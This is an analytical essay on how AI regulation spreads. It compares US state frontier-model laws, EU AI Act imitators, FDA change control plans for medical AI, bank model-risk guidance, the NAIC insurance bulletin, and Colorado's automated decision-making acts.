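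Officials' reluctance to depart from the template has helped to preserve it. In 2024 Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a privacy bill that would have let consumers sue, arguing that the right to sue would make the state a "national outlier" and would make it seem more hostile to businesses than other states. The first argument is emulation in the broader, sociological sense and the second is competition, so even a public explanation does not always separate the two.

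### Near-identical laws on the most capable models

States have copied one another most closely in laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. These laws are not sector-specific, but they are a useful comparison. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York's governor signed a different law that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, made it resemble California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended definition of a frontier model was "lifted nearly verbatim" from California. Illinois followed in July with a law that closely tracks the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

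| | California | New York, as first signed | New York, amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
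| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York probably copied California because states wanted matching rules. It cannot have been responding to the results of California's law, because Hochul and the legislators agreed on the changes before that law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as part of a state-led push for a national framework in place of federal regulation.

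Companies wanted matching rules too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged states to pass laws "that mirror one another" until Congress acts. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI had lobbied state by state for such laws. According to CSIS, the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft rules in several states and in the EU, and key state legislators coordinated their work.

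California, New York and Illinois have professional legislatures, which evidence from older policies suggests should copy less than others. They had the staff to write their own text and chose not to, so close copying does not always indicate weak capacity. Copying may also have been more likely because these laws regulate a handful of companies, each of which sells much the same model in every state. A hiring rule regulates thousands of employers with no such common product, and the sponsors of New York State's hiring bills rewrote the city's law instead of copying it.

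Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that a Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text, but that most other states' bills on these models added to it, for example with plans to protect children.

### Foreign laws that resemble the EU AI Act

Most of the laws said to copy the EU AI Act are in other languages, so word-matching software is little help in tracing its influence. Researchers have to compare the laws' structure and look for unusual categories they share. The treatment of hiring software is better evidence of copying than the most often cited feature, a set of risk levels with strict duties for "high-risk" uses, because regulators sorted medical devices by risk long before the Act.

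| Law or bill | How it covers hiring software | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Lists recruitment, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, under a heading on employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | These duties apply from December 2027 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338, as introduced in 2023 | Lists recruitment, screening, filtering and evaluating candidates as high-risk, with the same three-part description of the field | The Senate passed a revised text in December 2024 |
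| South Korea, AI Basic Act, 2024 | Counts judgements that significantly affect a person's rights or duties, such as hiring and loan screening, as "high-impact" | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, 2025 | Defines high risk by the possible harm to life, health, rights or public interests, and leaves the list of systems to the prime minister | In force since March 2026 |

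Brazil's bill is the clearest case of borrowing. It groups hiring, managing workers and access to self-employment as the EU Act does, and a drafter starting from Brazilian labour law would be unlikely to group them in exactly that way. The bill grew out of the work of a commission of jurists that studied foreign regulation in 2022, when the EU Act was still a draft. But the commission's bill gave people affected by AI a list of rights, including rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, whereas the EU Act mainly places duties on companies.

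South Korea's law, like the EU's, requires extra safeguards for certain uses of AI, such as risk management and human oversight. But it bans no uses, and much of it is about supporting the industry. Its largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas a breach of the EU's high-risk duties can cost €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Its extra safety duties for the largest models start at 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the American state laws, rather than the EU's 10²⁵. South Korea therefore seems to have combined ideas from several places. Vietnam's law has three risk levels, though an earlier draft was closer to the EU's four.

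A study of how EU AI rules spread should also cover governments that chose a different approach. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and sets no fines. Canada's bill on high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Kazakhstan, by contrast, enacted a law in 2025 that bans manipulation and social scoring, as the EU does. These few examples suggest that the EU's general approach spreads more easily than its detailed duties or penalties. They show little about the motives of legislators, who may have admired the EU, wanted to ease trade with it or found its categories convenient.

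None of these governments can have been copying a proven success, because the EU AI Act takes effect in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, followed in August 2026. In May 2026, the EU delayed the duties on high-risk uses, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

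South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties for hiring and lending, although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Employers and lenders there will produce some of the first evidence on how such duties work, which European regulators can study before the EU's duties begin.

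## Networks of regulators: medical and financial AI rules

Many of the rules on AI in medicine and finance came from specialist regulators, who met, exchanged drafts and adopted similar guidance under existing laws rather than new AI legislation. Scholars of international relations call these groups transgovernmental networks because the member agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts.

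The four mechanisms of diffusion only partly describe how rules spread through networks of regulators. Members learn from one another's experience and copy agencies they respect, often in the same meeting. They may also write a text together before any of them adopts it. Diffusion research usually looks for an early adopter and its followers, but a joint draft may have no early adopter.

### Planned changes to medical AI

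A regulator's approval of a medical device covers the version it reviewed, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. This is awkward for AI because manufacturers can often improve a model by retraining it on new data. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original device. Manufacturers can then make the changes covered by the plan, as the plan specifies, without applying again.

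Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and which test results count as a pass. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, without letting its sensitivity, the share of real crises it catches, fall by more than a fixed margin. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original software catches 90 percent and the margin is two points. In tests on 1,800 real crises, the retrained model catches 1,620, again 90 percent. If the original figure is treated as exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for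 the new one starts at about 88.6 percent, above the 88 percent limit. The update passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. If the model caught 90 percent of only 400 test cases, the interval would start at about 87.1 percent, and the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan.

If the retrained model passes its tests, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and records the change. If the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict a crisis, it needs a new submission before it can advertise this, because the plan did not specify how to test predictions. The FDA would also require a new submission for a planned change if the manufacturer departed from the protocol, for example by judging the model's answers against a different standard.

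### Who moved first

The FDA was the first to propose predetermined change control plans, in a discussion paper in April 2019, but Japan was the first to put such a system into law. *Regulatory Updates on Medical Devices in Japan* (Kusakabe, 2021), a presentation to a forum of regulators and companies, reports that Japan's parliament amended its medical device law in November 2019 and that the change took effect on 1 September 2020. In February 2020, before the Japanese change took effect, the FDA authorised a device with such a plan, a heart ultrasound program that guides the person taking the images. Congress did not write the plans into law until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

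Japan probably did not copy the FDA's paper, because the Japanese government sent its bill to parliament in March 2019, a few weeks before the paper appeared. The Japanese system's name, "post-approval change management protocol", comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use such protocols to agree production changes in advance. Officials in the two countries may have discussed the idea earlier, but the dates and the name suggest that Japan adapted a tool it knew from medicines.

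After approval, a manufacturer in Japan must notify the regulator of each planned change and wait 30 days before making it, under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Handling Application for Confirming Change Plans for Medical Devices* (2020), whereas a manufacturer in the United States only has to keep records. Both laws cover every type of device, but Japan asks for extra documents on AI, including procedures for controlling a device whose performance will change after it goes on sale.

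| Jurisdiction | Main steps | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Law passed in November 2019 | In force since September 2020 |
| United States | Discussion paper in 2019, statute in December 2022 | Statute in force, with current guidance from August 2025 |
| Canada | Draft guidance in 2023, final guidance in February 2025 | Manufacturers can include a plan in a licence application |
| United Kingdom | Government decision in 2022 to provide for plans in its device rules, joint principles in 2023 | Joint principles apply as guidance; reform of the device rules has run years late |
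| European Union | AI Act, 2024, exempts changes that a provider set out in advance from a new assessment | Duties for medical devices start in August 2028 |

The FDA told manufacturers that section 515C was "self-executing", so they could submit plans before any guidance existed. The guidance binds neither the agency nor companies. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market.

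Joint drafting is clearest in the British and Canadian cases. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles for developing medical AI. Two years later they published five more for change plans, which should be narrow in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product. Canada's guidance uses the American name for the plans. The three agencies' documents resemble one another because the same officials wrote the principles behind them, so the similarity reveals little about which agency followed which.

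The International Medical Device Regulators Forum extends this work to more countries. Regulators founded it in 2011 to succeed the Global Harmonization Task Force. Its members include the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, China and the United Kingdom, but it cannot bind them. In 2014 it published a way of sorting medical software by risk, which the FDA drew on for its 2019 paper. It published common definitions for machine learning devices in 2022, and in January 2025 it issued its own version of the ten principles that the American, Canadian and British agencies had written. Japan's national system has different origins, but manufacturers there file the papers for a change plan in a format that the old task force agreed on.

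Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, also publishes evidence that foreign regulators could use. In 2025 it decided to list every product with a confirmed change plan and to update the list every six months, according to its *Disclosure of Information Related to the Application for Confirmation* (2025). Foreign regulators can count how many manufacturers use the system, although the list does not show whether the changes made patients safer.

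### Insurers, therapists and state legislatures

American states regulate doctors and most health insurance, and their legislatures, rather than a network of regulators, have written the main limits on AI in those fields. California's Senate Bill 1120, signed in September 2024, was an early and influential example. Insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The law allows only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it requires AI tools to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data.

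Part of this idea came from federal regulators. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, told the programme's private insurers that an algorithm could not base coverage decisions on a larger data set while ignoring the individual patient. California applied a similar test to insurers under state law, and at least four other states followed in 2025.

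| State | Limit on AI in decisions to refuse care | In force | Party control when enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A clinician must decide, and the tool may not rely only on group data | January 2025 | Democratic |
| Texas, SB 815 | Software may not make a refusal, wholly or partly | September 2025 | Republican |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Close to California's, with regular reviews of the tool | October 2025 | Democratic |
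| Nebraska, LB 77 | AI may not be the only basis for a refusal | January 2026 | Republican governor and majority in an officially non-partisan legislature |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must review each refusal personally; the final text does not mention AI | July 2026 | Republican legislature, Democratic governor |

Rules that protect individuals from private firms have mostly spread among Democratic states, but Texas has the strictest wording on insurers' use of AI. Pressure from doctors is a likely reason. The California Medical Association sponsored California's bill, and doctors generally dislike having insurers overrule them. A Republican legislature may find it easier to restrict an industry when a respected profession asks for it. Idaho's legislature similarly limited court software when bail companies wanted it to. The new rule also fitted existing law, since many states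 already required a clinician to sign refusals.

Maryland's text repeats California's requirement about group data, which is good evidence of borrowing. The Texas and Nebraska texts differ enough from California's that they may share only the idea. Like other rules on "solely" automated decisions, Nebraska's lets an insurer comply by adding a reviewer who usually agrees with the software. State laws also do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans. Such plans cover most Americans insured through a private employer.

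States regulated therapy chatbots at about the same time but in different ways. Utah, under Republican control, enacted HB 452 in March 2025. It requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI, and gives suppliers that maintain a governance policy a defence against certain alleged violations. In June, Nevada, with a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor, barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Illinois, under Democratic control, went furthest in August with HB 1806. It bars anyone from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and lets therapists use AI only for what *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) calls defined "supplementary support".

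These three laws came within five months of one another, too quickly for anyone to learn from their results. They look more like separate responses to the same products than copies. In the wider set of bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, legislatures moved away from broad duties, such as impact assessments, and towards disclosure in particular fields. Health was among the subjects they legislated on most often.

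Legislatures have since turned to companion chatbots. *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids* (Levy, 2026) describes New York's restrictions as farther-reaching than earlier ones. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to.

### How bank supervisors check models

Bank supervisors had a well-developed method for checking statistical models long before most governments considered AI. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The guidance applied to models used for purposes such as approving loans, valuing investments and setting capital.

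Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which informed people who did not build a model examine it critically and can get it changed. They need an incentive to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their findings. Even a skilled colleague of the modeller would lack the incentive if their bonus depended on the model.

Validation under the 2011 guidance had three elements:

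- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers check whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** staff check that the model still works as markets and customers change, and record how often people override it.
- **Outcomes analysis:** staff compare predictions with what happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers, or 4 percent, will default. If defaults were independent, the number would usually vary by chance between about 362 and 438. If 470 borrowers default, the bank should investigate whether the model is missing something. Real defaults rise together in a recession, so the range should be wider, and reviewers have to decide by how much.

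The guidance expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate models bought from vendors as well as their own. It never required a test for discrimination like the one in New York City's hiring law. It addressed the risk that a bad model poses to the bank, and other laws protected borrowers.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) shows that the change did more than leave out generative AI and end criticism of banks that depart from the text.

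| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, with lighter work for smaller ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as its purpose and changes justify |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Depends on the rigour of the review more than on how the bank organises it |
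| Use before validation | The bank records the gap and adds controls | An urgent business need can justify it, with more attention to limits |

Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

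### The guidance abroad

The American method had by then reached other supervisors. In 2017, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued Guideline E-23 on model risk for banks and other deposit-takers. A new version, published in September 2025 and taking effect in May 2027, also covers insurers and expressly includes AI.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles borrow the American requirement that banks give their models "effective challenge". They also copy the American definition of a model almost word for word, but replace "quantitative estimates" at the end with "output", which may also be qualitative. This makes the British principles easier to apply to software that produces text.

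The Monetary Authority of Singapore wrote guidance specifically for AI rather than for models in general. It issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018 and a paper on good practice at banks in December 2024. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. The authority shares American regulators' concerns with inventories, validation and monitoring, but its wording is less clearly borrowed from theirs.

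The supervisors of international banks meet regularly, notably in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for bank capital. Those standards let banks use their own models, and the 2011 guidance cites the standards as one reason models had become so common. Supervisors in several countries faced the same problem at the same time, so they could have written similar rules without any copying, though that would not easily explain the British definition. Large foreign banks with American operations were already following the American guidance there, so a British version of it probably cost them less than a new design would have.

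The American withdrawal has had no automatic effect in other countries, where the 2011 text now has more force than it does at home. Britain's principles remain, and Canada is about to extend its own to institutions that the American guidance never covered. Legislatures can repeal copied laws, as the Colorado case showed for AI, but a supervisor abroad has no reason to drop a method only because American regulators did.

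### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

States supervise insurance in the United States, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). On 4 December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. According to McDermott (2024), a committee with members from 15 states drafted it to remind insurers that existing laws, such as the bans on unfair trade practices, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, and Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, called it an "interpretive bulletin" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*.

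The NAIC model bulletin calls for insurers to have a written AI programme. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* lists the bulletin's subjects as governance, consumer notice, risk management, vendors and replies to regulators' questions, and reports that states adopted the text with little or no material change.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC's list (2026). Law firms reported 24 states as early as March 2025, but the dates on the list show that this figure included the District. Seven states adopted the bulletin within four months and 21 jurisdictions within 13 months. Between late March 2025 and May 2026, only Hawaii joined. Rapid adoption ended at about half the states, so a forecast based on the first year would have been far too high.

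California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance on the subject. Three of them are among the country's largest insurance markets and have staff who can write their own text, which fits the evidence that big governments copy less. Half of the 24 adopting states voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and half for Kamala Harris, but Harris won fewer states, so a larger share of hers adopted (12 of 19, against 12 of 31).

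Colorado's entry is the only formal regulation on the NAIC's list. It implements the state's 2021 law on insurers' data and is more prescriptive than the NAIC's model bulletin, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024). The bulletin has spread to 25 jurisdictions. California may write something new. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state's insurance department was gathering information from insurers.

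The network's work continues after states adopt the bulletin. In March 2026, 12 states began testing a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about their AI. Some included the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Officials from the 12 states met almost weekly to compare results. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, reported on this work at an August meeting attended by officials from 39 states, 20 of them from states that had not adopted the bulletin. A map of adoptions leaves out this influence, because an examiner from Florida or Ohio can take ideas home without any state issuing a document.

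### How the channels compare

| Rule | Speed | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance bulletin, 2023 | 25 jurisdictions in just over two years | Almost unchanged | Guidance that restates binding law |
| Medical change plans | Japan in 2020, the United States in 2022, Canada in 2025 | Shared principles, different procedures | Statute in Japan and the United States, guidance in Canada |
| Bank model guidance, 2011 | Six years to Canada, twelve to Britain | Close copying in Britain | Supervisors' expectations, now much weaker in the United States |
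| Limits on AI refusals of care, 2024 | At least four more states within a year | Close in Maryland, varied elsewhere | Statute |
| New York City's hiring audit, 2021 | No known copy enacted in five years | Sponsors rewrote it | City law with fines |

A network of regulators does not by itself make a rule spread quickly. British bank guidance came twelve years after the American guidance. The insurance bulletin spread faster because its text was already written, it relied on powers that commissioners already had, and it added few new requirements. Legislatures can also act fast, as Maryland's did on job interviews, but a bill can fail at many points, while a commissioner who supports the bulletin can usually just sign it.

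Comparing 25 adoptions of the bulletin with none of the hiring audit exaggerates the network's success, because adopting the bulletin requires little of a state and the text has limited force of its own. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, the bulletin "carries no authority" and deliberately leaves bias and harm undefined. New York City's hiring audit law at least told employers which ratio to calculate.

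### Expertise and public debate

Critics of regulator networks object that officials settle important questions among themselves. Colorado's legislature voted in public on its 2021 law on insurers' data, so voters could see who supported it. Most of the 24 states that adopted the bulletin held no vote on it, and only four of them elect their insurance commissioner. The problem is worse because the bulletin does not define bias, and Colorado's parties and lobby groups had disagreed about what bias means.

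The process is more open than the objection suggests. The FDA asked 18 questions in its 2019 paper, consulted a committee of patients in 2020 and published a draft for comment in 2023. The insurance commissioners publish minutes and take comments on drafts, and they planned two rounds of comment on the examiners' questions before adopting them in the autumn of 2026. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that insurers have used these opportunities to object. But consultations on technical drafts tend to attract companies that must comply, and few job applicants, borrowers or patients would know that a draft existed. These consultations improve the rules but do little to settle who should make them.

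Defenders of networks answer that they keep rules with people who know the field. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, defended coordinated state supervision of AI against federal pre-emption as necessary and effective. New York City's hiring law supports part of this argument. The city's consumer protection agency waited for complaints, whereas insurance examiners can already inspect a company's files and can add questions about AI to their inspections. A medical reviewer who knows how a monitor fails is also better placed than a legislator to decide how much sensitivity a manufacturer may give up.

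The results so far are less impressive than the argument. In May 2025, Holland & Knight (2025) found no sign of significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, told the August 2026 meeting that companies mostly answered questions about AI governance by saying that a person was involved. He had heard this largely in conversation and had seen few written procedures, although the bulletin asks for a written programme. AM Best does not collect such documents systematically, so this is one informed observer's impression. The examiners' pilot is a better test because it requires companies to answer the same questions in several states, but it had not finished when he spoke.

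Expert control also makes a rule easy to withdraw. The three federal bank agencies replaced fifteen years of model supervision with a joint letter, without a vote in Congress, whereas Colorado's legislature had to pass a new statute to replace its AI act. A bank that had built a validation department to satisfy its examiners could lawfully shrink it the next day, as long as its lending remained safe and legal.

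## From one sector to many

Insurance commissioners and bank supervisors mostly borrowed rules from colleagues in their own field. Rules also spread between fields, as the definitions in Maryland's hiring law did. Other fields usually adopt a specific requirement, such as a notice or an audit. They tend not to adopt the enforcement practice, because it depends on an agency with its own staff and powers.

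A rule seems to spread to other sectors most easily when it applies to an event that many sectors share. Banks, landlords and employers all turn people down, so a requirement to explain refusals can work for all of them. By contrast, a limit on how many crises a patient monitor may miss is useful only to a medical regulator.

### The notice of refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added other grounds, such as race and age, and gave refused applicants a right to know the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history explaining that applicants benefit from knowing, for example, that a recent job change counted against them. From 1989 creditors also had to tell business applicants about their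 right to written reasons, according to the Federal Reserve (1999).

Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. Under an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender, insurer or employer that refuses someone because of a report from a credit bureau or similar agency must name the agency. Congress covered all three fields because the bureaus sold reports to all of them.

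In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed a notice that combines the two and extends them to other fields. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make companies state the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal and would not let them rely on their "internal standards or policies". Both phrases come from Regulation B. If the person asked, a company would also have to name each source of its data, much as the 1970 law requires for credit bureaus.

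Colorado's draft also adds to the credit rule's requirements. A landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, Regulation B lets a lender refuse an incomplete application and give incompleteness as the reason. Colorado's draft would also make the company list what was missing. A company that could not explain how its software had affected a decision would be in breach. The CFPB took the same position on lenders' complex models in 2022.

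Some of the draft's examples are less demanding. A company could give "health condition information" as its reason, and the person would not learn which fact to dispute.

Europe's rule on automated decisions comes from the French law of 1978, so the similarity between explanation duties in Colorado and the EU is not the result of copying.

### The impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written study of a project's likely harms, which its sponsor must finish before going ahead. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to publish one before major actions that significantly affect the environment. An agency may still choose a harmful option, but the public can comment and a court can halt the project if the study is inadequate.

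Privacy officials in several countries adapted the idea in the 1990s, and in 2002 Congress made federal agencies assess new computer systems that handle personal information. The GDPR extended the duty to companies in 2018. They must assess any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which includes basing important decisions on automated profiles. A company carries out the assessment itself, does not have to publish the result, and must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains.

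Canada's federal government adapted the assessment to automated decisions in 2019. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies. At the top two levels, which start above 50 percent, a person must make the final decision. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15 percent, so a system that scored 58 percent would drop to about 49 percent and would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

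The EU AI Act will require another kind of impact assessment, covering effects on fundamental rights, from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess high-risk systems every year.

Impact assessments became less public as they spread from environmental law to data protection. Opponents of a dam can read the government's study and sue over it, but a company's data protection assessment usually stays in its own files. A legislature that copies the data protection version requires the paperwork but omits the outside scrutiny that made environmental assessments effective.

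### Product safety rules in the EU AI Act

The EU took the structure of its AI Act from its law on goods. Since 1985 it has generally set broad safety requirements for products such as toys and machinery and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Regulators presume that a product made to those standards complies with the requirements. Medical device rules added classes of risk, so a bandage needs less checking than a pacemaker.

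Under the AI Act, a company selling high-risk hiring software will have to go through much the same steps as a manufacturer:

1. Set up risk management, documentation, automatic logs and a means of human oversight.
2. Check the system against the Act's requirements, which most companies may do themselves.
3. Sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, the symbol on toys and electrical goods.
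4. Register the system in an EU database, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

The instrument was legally easy to extend because the same institutions already ran it and it already covered AI in lifts and medical devices. The standards were harder to extend. Those that companies needed were not ready for August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to apply, and this was one of the EU's main reasons for delaying the duties.

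### China's algorithm registry

China built its algorithm registry for recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos people see. Rules that took effect on 1 March 2022 require companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register within ten working days of launch. They must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China what type of algorithm they use, where they apply it and how they assessed it, and then display a filing number on their website or app.

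In January 2023 the government extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, and in August 2023 to generative AI services for the public. The August rules also require a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, a provider tests its model with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. In practice, companies have to finish this before launch, so the filing, which used to follow a product's release, now works more like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process.

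The registry reached generative AI 17 months after it opened, while the American notice of refusal took almost half a century to reach a general AI law. One reason the registry spread faster is that a single agency held authority over all three technologies and did not need to persuade another government or regulator. The step to generative AI was also smaller than it looks, because the 2022 rules already covered software that generates content.

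### Colorado's insurance law and the 2024 act

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. It requires the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance after consulting those affected. The commissioner started with life insurers in 2023 and extended the governance rules to car and health insurers in 2025.

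On 17 May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act with a similar aim for eight fields, including lending, employment, health care and legal services. S&P Global (2026) reported that developers and users of "high-risk" AI had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and that each violation could cost $20,000.

The legislators took most of the text from a Connecticut bill by Senator James Maroney rather than simply widening the insurance law. Maroney and Colorado's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, belonged to the same working group of state legislators. The Connecticut bill failed that spring after the governor threatened a veto, so a map of enacted laws would show Colorado as the pioneer.

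The act also lacked a specialist regulator to write separate rules for each product, the feature that had suited the 2021 law to insurance. Instead, the attorney general would have enforced the same duty of care in hospitals, banks and schools. The act treated insurers subject to the 2021 law as compliant, so it did not displace the earlier law it resembled.

Polis signed the act but objected, in a letter to legislators, that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked them to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on a revision in 2025 and instead postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. The governor's working group then drafted a replacement built around disclosure, which Boudjalis describes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. A bill followed on 1 May 2026, passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and became law on 14 May,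 according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

### What Colorado dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the provisions for carrying it out, but keeps most of the rights of affected people.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
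| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Notice that AI is in use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
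| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Colorado's bill defines human review more strictly than Washington's face recognition law does. Colorado's reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

Companies remain liable for discrimination under older state law, and courts are to divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the tool. The act also voids contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a vendor can no longer make its customers pay for discrimination that the vendor caused.

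The act covers seven fields, but exemptions narrow its reach. It again treats insurers covered by the 2021 law as compliant, and most hospitals, doctors and health insurers only have to give patients a general notice. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt. Lenders can add the information Colorado requires to the refusal letters they send under federal law, and schools can use their existing procedures for student records. The exemptions for insurers and health care do not cover decisions about their own staff. Most of the act's new effects will be in hiring, housing, public benefits and some financial services, even though it looks like an omnibus law.

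### The attorney general's rules

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. His office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out the timetable, from a first draft on 11 August 2026 to a public hearing on 26 October. A revised draft came out on 6 October.

In the August draft, Weiser's department restored a requirement that companies give reasons for a refusal. The 2024 act required the principal reasons, but the legislature dropped this in the 2026 act, which requires only a description of the decision and the software's role. The draft's requirement of specific reasons therefore goes beyond the words of the statute. If a company challenges the rule, the department can point out that the legislature told the attorney general to clarify what the notices should contain.

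The most disputed point is how much software must influence a decision before the act applies. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the October draft presumes that the software mattered if a person saw its output about an applicant and made a decision consistent with it. The company would then have to prove otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

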